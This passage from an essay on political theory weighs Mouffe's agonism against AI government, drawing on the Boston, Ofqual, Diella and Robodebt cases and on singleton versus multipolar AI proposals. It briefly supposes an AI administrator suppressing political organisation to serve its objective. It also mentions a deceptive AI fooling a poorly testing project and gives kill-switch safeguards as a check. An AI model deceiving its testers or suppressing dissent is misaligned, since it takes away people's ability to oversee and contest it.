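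Two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. By contrast, Bade, Kurschilgen and their co-authors (2016) asked Germans about decisions made by referendum, by a party in a representative system or by an expert committee. On important issues, people accepted the results of referendums more readily, especially those who disagreed with the result. Mouffe is chiefly concerned with these people and issues.

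In another study, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that people reward politicians for listening and explaining, even more than for following majority opinion. But the reward depends on people believing that the politicians really paid attention, and those on the losing side of a decision found this hard to believe. An AI administrator that tried to win the losers over by considering every objection and explaining its decisions could therefore face much the same suspicion as one that had considered none.

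These experiments weaken the displacement claim without refuting it. Participants who read that experts had banned religious symbols in their schools could still vote for a party that promised to lift the ban, so none of them had lost the means of ever winning. Being unwilling to accept a decision is also different from regarding its supporters as enemies. Still, the results suggest that an administrator that gave most people what they wanted would make few enemies among them, however it reached its decisions. The displacement claim would then apply mainly to people who kept losing.

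### Boston's school start times, 2017

Officials have already let algorithms make decisions that many people hated and some protested. In 2017, Boston's public school district asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work out better school start times. This is difficult because each bus serves several schools in turn, so changing one school's start time affects others. Teenagers do better when school starts later, but parents of small children don't want them coming home in the dark. The researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, later reported that their plan would have cut the share of high-school students who started before eight o'clock from 74% to 6%.

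In December the district announced new times for about 85% of its schools. Some elementary schools would have opened at 7:15 a.m., so working parents would have needed childcare from early afternoon. Parents filled public meetings, some with signs that read "Families over algorithms". The superintendent withdrew the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after the announcement.

Most of the protesters' anger seems to have been about the outcome, although they blamed the algorithm on their signs. Parents in other American districts have fought just as hard against start times that people drew up by hand. Families also complained of exclusion, because they first saw the plan when it was finished and had only a few months to rearrange their lives around it. Kade Crockford, a civil-liberties campaigner, and Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, pointed to an older exclusion, arguing that the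 existing timetable had favoured white students and that the algorithm would have shared out the good start times more evenly. Some of the protesters were thus defending an advantage, while families who had put up with bad start times for years had never turned out to protest in such numbers.

The protesters won within weeks, and no lasting camps of enemies formed. Mouffe would expect this where people can pressure a mayor and a school committee, but anyone would expect the same of people who got what they asked for, so the case barely tests her claim.

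### England's exam grades, 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled the A-level exams that decide most university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous, and using them would have raised results sharply. Ofqual therefore relied on a formula for most classes that weren't very small. The formula started from the grades that earlier pupils at the same school had achieved in the subject, adjusted them for how the 2020 class had done in previous exams, and assigned them to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

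Suppose a school had 20 pupils taking chemistry and the formula, after the adjustment, predicted two A grades and no A*, the highest grade. The two top-ranked pupils would get an A. The first of them could not get an A*, however able she was, because of how earlier pupils had done. In very small classes Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead, and private schools had more of these classes.

On 13 August, pupils learned that about 39% of grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Many lost their university places. Demonstrators gathered outside the education department in London and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government backed down and let pupils have their teachers' grade wherever it was higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although his government had asked Ofqual to hold grades close to those of earlier years.

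The outcome mattered a great deal, since the protests died down once the grades went up, even though pupils had gained no more say in how they were assessed. The higher grades removed the damage but did not answer the pupils' other complaint, which was about their standing. The formula had judged them partly by strangers' results, and they could not appeal on the grounds that they were better than their school's record.

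The government cancelled exams again in 2021, but teachers decided the grades without a formula, and nothing like the protests of 2020 followed. That may suggest people had objected to the formula itself, but nearly 45% of A-level grades in 2021 were an A or an A*, compared with about 25% before the pandemic. It is therefore unclear how people would have reacted if teachers had lowered as many grades as the formula did.

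### Albania's AI minister since 2025

Albania's AI system Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. On 11 September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The Tirana Times reported that a presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella.

A week later, the avatar addressed parliament from two large screens and told members that it had "no personal ambition or interests" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

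The opposition had reasons to be furious besides the government's claim that Diella was disinterested, though the conflict looks like the one Mouffe predicts such claims will provoke. The broadcaster DW notes that the protesting members already disputed the legitimacy of the election. They also believed that Diella would help the government hide corruption, though they didn't explain how. They were treating Rama as an illegitimate opponent before he made Diella a minister.

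Their suspicion of the people behind Diella soon looked more reasonable. In December 2025, a court put senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that runs Diella, under house arrest. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and that more than €40 million in assets was under a seizure order. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

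By Diella's first anniversary in September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had pointed out the irony of an anti-corruption minister whose makers were under investigation. Rama still defended Diella at the United Nations that month. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him saying that his government had created it to make services more accessible and the state more accountable.

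Diella does not appear to have decided a single tender. AlgorithmWatch noted in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the government had not published how the software would work. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still technically a chatbot in February 2026, and that the actor Anila Bisha was suing for €1 million over the use of her face and voice. In November, Rama presented a new procurement system in which technology will support every stage while people keep making the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. He said Diella was still "being prepared" to offer algorithms for the process. Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

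Nobody has lost a contract because of a decision by Diella, so Albanians have had no such decision to oppose. It also hasn't excluded anyone from politics, since Rama still governs and voters can remove him. The case is better evidence about how people respond to the claim that an AI official is neutral. Rama presented Diella as an official with no interests, but his opponents focused on the people behind it, who did have interests. It might be just as hard to persuade people that no one's interests were behind an AI administrator with real power.

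### The prediction of quiet

Some critics of algorithmic government think it will prevent opposition from forming at all, rather than make it more hostile. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) compares such government with Hobbes's sovereign, the Leviathan, and argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation more than the Leviathan does. *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan* (2019) had already made the comparison, and argued that algorithmic governance eliminates the political because it works best when people comply and give up contesting it.

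Törnberg and Uitermark, in *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, describe how this could happen without threats. They are writing about digital platforms, whose owners make some choices easier and more rewarding than others and then rely on people's own activity. The owners seldom forbid anything. Someone who has never received an order has nothing definite to refuse, and she may not know that her neighbour saw different options.

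Personalised decisions also make it harder for people to discover that others have lost out too. In Boston, every family could see the full list of new school start times. If the district had instead changed bus times one family at a time over three years, a crowd might never have gathered. In England, pupils all received their results on the same morning, and by lunchtime newspapers had reported that 39% of grades had gone down.

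Something closer to this happened in Australia. From 2016 the government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. It spread a person's income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six seemed to have cheated. Each person received a separate letter, and many paid because they assumed the mistake was theirs. Volunteers began collecting people's stories on a website called #NotMyDebt in early 2017. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose in court, and it eventually refunded or cancelled more than a billion Australian dollars of debts.

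Robodebt partly supports the prediction that excluded people will stay quiet. The scheme lasted for years, not weeks like the Boston plan, partly because its victims were poor and had trouble finding one another. But they did, and they could turn to courts, journalists and an opposition party. An administrator that also controlled these channels might have kept them quiet for much longer.

If critics are right that excluding conflict produces quiet rather than more hostility, the objection to AI government loses its sixth premise. But the villagers would still have no standing, and officials could cite the calm as proof that everyone agreed.

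### Telling enmity, quiet and contentment apart

An administrator that receives few complaints may have satisfied people, discouraged them or kept them from noticing what they have in common. Its own records would look much the same in all three cases, so researchers would have to intervene to tell them apart.

For instance, an agency could tell a random half of the people it refuses how many others it has refused for the same reason, and offer to put them in touch. If the people it tells organise while the rest stay silent, the silence came from isolation. If hardly anyone in either half organises, and nearly all of them say in a confidential survey that they would leave the system as it is, contentment is the better explanation. People who say they want to change the system but see no point in trying are discouraged. If the displacement claim is right, they will become more hostile than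 similar people who can still vote to change it.

On Mouffe's account, people who can't fight over the AI administrator's objective may turn on immigrants or a religious minority instead, and never mention the administrator. A study that counted only protests against the AI would miss this hostility. The surveys should therefore ask how people regard other groups, starting before the administrator takes over.

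None of the cases so far comes close to such a test. The English protests lasted less than a week and the Boston ones a few weeks. In both, the opponents of the decision won, and elected politicians could reverse it at any time. Diella has had no power that anyone could take away. These cases show that people will fight an algorithm's decision when its harm is visible and widely shared, and that they look for a person to hold responsible. They can't show whether people would grow more bitter or get used to it after ten years of losing to a system that no human could overrule.

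The studies of ethnic exclusion are a better guide because they cover long periods and real losses of power, although those groups faced human rivals. They suggest that the danger is greatest for groups that have lost power recently and can organise. In a handover, every political party would lose power on the same day. Whether the parties could still organise would depend largely on the administrator, which would have a reason to stop them if its objective rewarded social peace.

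## One global AI administrator or several powers

A party suppressed at home can sometimes survive abroad. South Africa banned the African National Congress in 1960, and its exiled leaders ran it from Zambia and other countries until the government lifted the ban in 1990. If a single AI administrator governed the whole world, a banned party would have no other country to go to. There would also be no rival armies, and some people think only a single world authority could reliably prevent war between states armed with advanced AI. But Mouffe thinks such an authority would leave dissenters no place from which to oppose it.

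### Mouffe's case against a unified world

Mouffe argues against cosmopolitans, who want everyone to be a citizen of the world with the same rights and duties. She calls this a "dangerous illusion" in *On the Political* (quoted in Thaler's *The Illusion of Purity*, 2010). She holds that every order is hegemonic, so institutions for all humanity would implement one power's worldview, and that power would identify its interests with humanity's. Its opponents would then look like criminals or monsters, because they would seem to oppose humanity rather than a government.

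In *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar*, Mouffe (2010) predicts that those who try to impose Western democracy everywhere will present people who reject it as "enemies of civilization". She adds that a supposed "Reign of Reason" could only disguise the rule of a dominant power that treated any disagreement as an illegitimate challenge to its "rational" leadership. She had the United States and its allies in mind, but the description would also fit a global AI administrator whose officials presented its objective as simply rational.

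In *Democracy in a Multipolar World*, Mouffe (2009) examines the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio's two-step plan for ending war. States would first agree not to attack one another and to settle disputes by negotiation. They would then submit to a common power strong enough to enforce the agreement. Bobbio wanted this power to be democratic and admitted that his plan was circular, since states can become democratic only in a fully democratic international society, which requires democratic states. Mouffe would stop after the first step. She argues that a power able to coerce every state would be a global hegemon, even if they had all voted to create it. She would settle for many separate agreements, any of which might break down.

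Mouffe wants several hegemonies instead of one, in a world organised around large regional units with their own values and institutions, a case she makes again in *Agonistics* (2013). She expects conflict between the regions to continue but thinks it less likely to become antagonistic. She does not expect the regions to become adversaries in the full sense, because they belong to no common political community and so cannot share a conflictual consensus. They can only make prudential agreements, which each region keeps out of self-interest.

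### What she takes from *The Nomos of the Earth*

In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt used *nomos*, the Greek word for law, to mean the basic division of land on which he thought every legal order rests. He admired the law between European states from the rise of the sovereign state to the First World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, every state could go to war on its own judgement, and lawyers did not ask which side was just. Each side could therefore treat the other as a lawful enemy, spare its civilians and make peace without first assigning blame. Schmitt thought this worked because the enemies were fighting over territory. Two peoples with their own land can stop fighting once they agree on a border, but a war for universal values can't be settled that way.

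According to TELOSscope's *Terror and Solidarity*, Schmitt suggested in 1952 that the Cold War might give way to several autonomous regional blocs. Mouffe adopts this idea, provided the new balance covers the whole world and not only Europe.

Schmitt's history gives her little support. The international lawyer Koskenniemi (2006) argues that Schmitt drew his picture of limited war from his theory of the absolutist state rather than from how Europeans actually fought, and that it closely matched what German public lawyers had written for diplomats after Napoleon. By Schmitt's account, the limits also depended on Europeans being free to seize land and fight without restraint on other continents. If regional powers divided up the whole world, they would have no such outlet.

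Elden's *Reading Schmitt geopolitically* traces Schmitt's idea of a regional bloc, or *Großraum*, to a lecture he gave in Kiel on 1 April 1939, two weeks after Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Schmitt argued that outside powers had no right to intervene in a central Europe under German domination. Mouffe doesn't want that kind of domination, but she needs a way to distinguish a region from an empire.

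### The period after September 2001

Mouffe's main evidence is the terrorism of the early 2000s and the American response to it. She applies her displacement claim to both, tracing them to the unchallenged hegemony of the United States after the Cold War. American leaders then described their enemies in moral terms, as when George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil" in 2002. Koskenniemi reports that the camp at Guantánamo Bay, where the United States held 660 prisoners from the war in Afghanistan outside the normal rules, reminded many Europeans of Schmitt.

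Mouffe's argument explains the response to the attacks better than it explains the attacks themselves. TELOSscope objects that people could still organise politically within their own countries, so it is unclear why a unipolar world would have left anyone in Britain, for instance, with no means of opposition but terrorism. Terrorist groups also have aims, including religious and anti-Semitic ones, that are not just reactions to American power. The timing also weakens Mouffe's argument, because terrorists killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, when two superpowers were competing, than in the following two decades. The lack of a rival power may be one cause of terrorism, but it seems unlikely to be the main one.

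### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine could all be singletons. The machine might interfere so little that people hardly noticed it.

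The best argument for a singleton is that it could stop arms races. Suppose two powers can each build an AI weapon. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both do, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each power gains by building the weapon whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. A singleton could forbid the weapon and enforce the ban.

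A similar argument applies to catastrophic misuse. If 200 states each have a 0.1% chance per year of letting somebody build a weapon that could kill most of humanity, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Even if most states policed themselves very well, the world would still be in great danger. A single agency could apply the strictest state's precautions everywhere.

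Bostrom thinks humanity will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he also describes the checks on bad government it would lose. When a state is badly run today, its people may emigrate, its rivals may overtake or invade it, and more successful societies may inspire its reformers. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance was good enough. Bostrom therefore shares much of Mouffe's worry without relying on her theory of the political.

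### Proposals for one project or many

More recent proposals concern who should build advanced AI, which might determine who governs the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The project's leaders would have to decide what rules the AGI should follow. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a large enough lead to become a de facto world government.

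Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommends a project modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier AI training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders together 15%, and countries would vote in proportion to their shares. Major decisions, including what the AI should aim at, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

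The nine founders would hold 67% between them, enough to settle the AI's aims without any other country's vote. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap access to the AI, some of the shares and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought concedes that this founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but considers it perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one nation. Mouffe would object to the idea of good standing because a country that wanted to build an AI with different aims would count as a rule-breaker rather than an adversary with a rival programme.

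Other writers are less sure that one project would be safer. *Should there be just one western AGI project* finds that merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them but concentrate power, and that the effect on the race with China is unclear. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a single organisation would reward the most ruthless people inside it and give attackers a single target. Such an organisation would also probably test its systems less thoroughly than many rivals would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily.

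*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states prevent the creation of superintelligence until people can develop it safely. This resembles the agreements that Mouffe accepts, since governments with very different values could all want to avoid extinction. But they might not keep such an agreement without a common power to enforce it, which is the problem that led Bobbio to his second step.

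### Exit, appeal and the status of dissenters

Someone who cannot bear how her country weighs homes against reservoirs can sometimes move to one that weighs them differently. Few people can afford to move, but governments that fear losing people have a reason to treat them better. If a world administrator applied one objective everywhere, she would live under that objective wherever she moved.

Dissenters can also appeal to a rival power, even if its motives are selfish. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in a case about segregated schools, that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. The Soviet government did not respect civil liberties, but its rivalry with the United States gave black Americans another argument against discrimination. A world administrator would have no rival that could gain from embarrassing it.

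Rival powers also affect how people see dissenters. A government may call an exile a criminal while the country next door honours her, so people can see that the charge is disputed. A world administrator would have no equal to contradict it. It might be kind to someone who rejected its objective, treating her as confused or unwell, but she would still have no recognised standing as an opponent.

### Whether a federal system would escape the objection

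Bostrom says that a singleton need not be monolithic, and that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. Suppose the world administrator let each region decide how highly to value a home and guaranteed everyone's right to move. The villagers could then go to a region that valued homes highly, and its existence would show that their view was legitimate.

The protection would depend on who set the limits of the regions' authority. The United States had free states and slave states, but in 1850 Congress passed a law under which slaveholders could recapture people who had escaped to the free states. Thousands went on to Canada. The division of powers within the federation had not protected the people who most needed it, and they were safe only under another power.

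A world parliament that could change the administrator's objective would provide a legitimate outlet for dissent. But a people of ten million would have about one vote in 800, and might lose every vote on matters that were vital to them and trivial to everyone else. A constitution could reserve such matters to the regions, provided somebody could stop the centre from ignoring those limits.

Forethought's proposal includes a physical safeguard of this kind. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model, so that the United States could not seize control alone. A similar arrangement could protect regions from a world administrator. But a region that could stop the administrator by itself would itself be a power, so the system would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. That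 region could also stop the administrator from preventing a war. A divided system therefore avoids Mouffe's objection only by giving up some of the security that was the reason for having one administrator. The switches would also belong to governments, so they would not help dissenters whose own government opposed them.

### Oppression within the regions

Mouffe accepts that some regions would not be democratic, and mentions China. She also thinks democracy can take forms unlike the Western one, for instance by giving community more weight than individual liberty. She follows the philosopher Raimundo Panikkar, who asks whether other cultures protect human dignity by means other than human rights. Mouffe says the people concerned should decide how to organise their societies. But in an undemocratic region they can't, and she does not say what outsiders should do about it.

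Her objection to AI government would apply in every region if each had its own AI administrator with an objective nobody could change. Most people would have no standing, even though their regions would have standing in relation to one another. They could leave only if their own administrator let them out and another let them in.

Smaller countries might not gain much independence either. Elden cites Schmitt's observation that a dominant power can leave a weaker state's borders intact while controlling its economy and intervening at will, and doubts that American, European, Chinese and Russian spheres of this kind would be better than a unipolar world. Santos's *Pluralizing hegemony or fueling conflict?* also criticises Mouffe's regional blocs and alternative democracies, based on how such ideas have worked in practice. These are serious criticisms of her proposal because she defends pluralism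 between regions much more firmly than within them.

### Great wars and nuclear weapons

Europe had several great powers in 1914, and the balance between them did not prevent the First World War. Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might fight, so two powers make one pair and five make ten. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each knows which rival to watch. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that more powers make war less likely, because each has more possible partners and can pay less attention to any one rival.

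Getting to a multipolar world could itself be dangerous. Thaler points out that weaker powers could balance the United States only by rearming, above all with nuclear weapons. If military strength comes to depend on AI, they would also have to build frontier systems quickly, joining the race that a singleton is supposed to prevent.

Mouffe can answer that American dominance has not been peaceful. Nuno Monteiro calculated that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. But those wars were much smaller than the two world wars, and a singleton would have far more control than the United States ever had.

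### Whether states can be adversaries

Thaler thinks regions can be adversaries only if they all accept some rules, which means Mouffe needs a minimal universal morality. In his view, if they accept none, they are in a state of nature where any of them may attack. He suggests human rights as the shared rules, and notes that Mouffe rejects competing legal principles within a country but wants competing versions of human rights between countries. He also asks how a democracy that followed her theory would treat a terrorist. He sees no reason why it would have to treat the terrorist as anything but an enemy, unless it recognised norms that protect outsiders as well as citizens.

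Mouffe's idea of prudential agreements partly answers this. The United States and the Soviet Union each hoped that the other's system would disappear, yet they set up a hotline in 1963 and limited missile defences in 1972. They needed some common understanding of what an agreement was, but not a common morality. However, powers that are only being prudent are closer to cautious enemies than to adversaries. Their restraint may end when one of them believes it can win, as it might after gaining a sudden lead in AI.

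The disagreement is also smaller than Thaler suggests. He accepts that any agreement on a list of human rights would be temporary and would follow political struggle, which is how Mouffe describes any consensus. They still differ over whether the list should then be beyond dispute.

### What evidence could bear on the choice

History offers only two modern cases to compare, one period with two superpowers and one with a single superpower, and nuclear weapons and trade changed during both. Still, the 1990s suggest that dissenters do not always gain from rivalry between great powers. Many dictators lost a foreign patron when the Cold War ended, and opposition parties in countries such as Benin and Zambia soon won elections. Researchers could study exit more directly by checking whether governments repress their opponents more after neighbouring countries stop admitting refugees.

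Tests of AI agreements would be more useful. Governments could hide training runs as an exercise, and inspectors could try to find them. Reliable detection would weaken the argument for a singleton, because several powers could then restrain one another without a higher authority, while repeated failures would strengthen it.

The choice also depends on how likely several powers would be to fight a war that destroyed civilisation. At a 0.5% chance per year, the risk over a century is about 39%, while at 0.1% it is under 10%. Someone who gave a singleton a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and considered the two disasters equally bad, would prefer the singleton at the higher rate and several powers at the lower one. Nobody knows the real probabilities. But several powers that survived could still unite later, whereas a singleton able to prevent every threat to its supremacy could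 be divided again only if it agreed. If the yearly risk of war is low enough to leave some time, that is a good reason to try agreements between the powers first.
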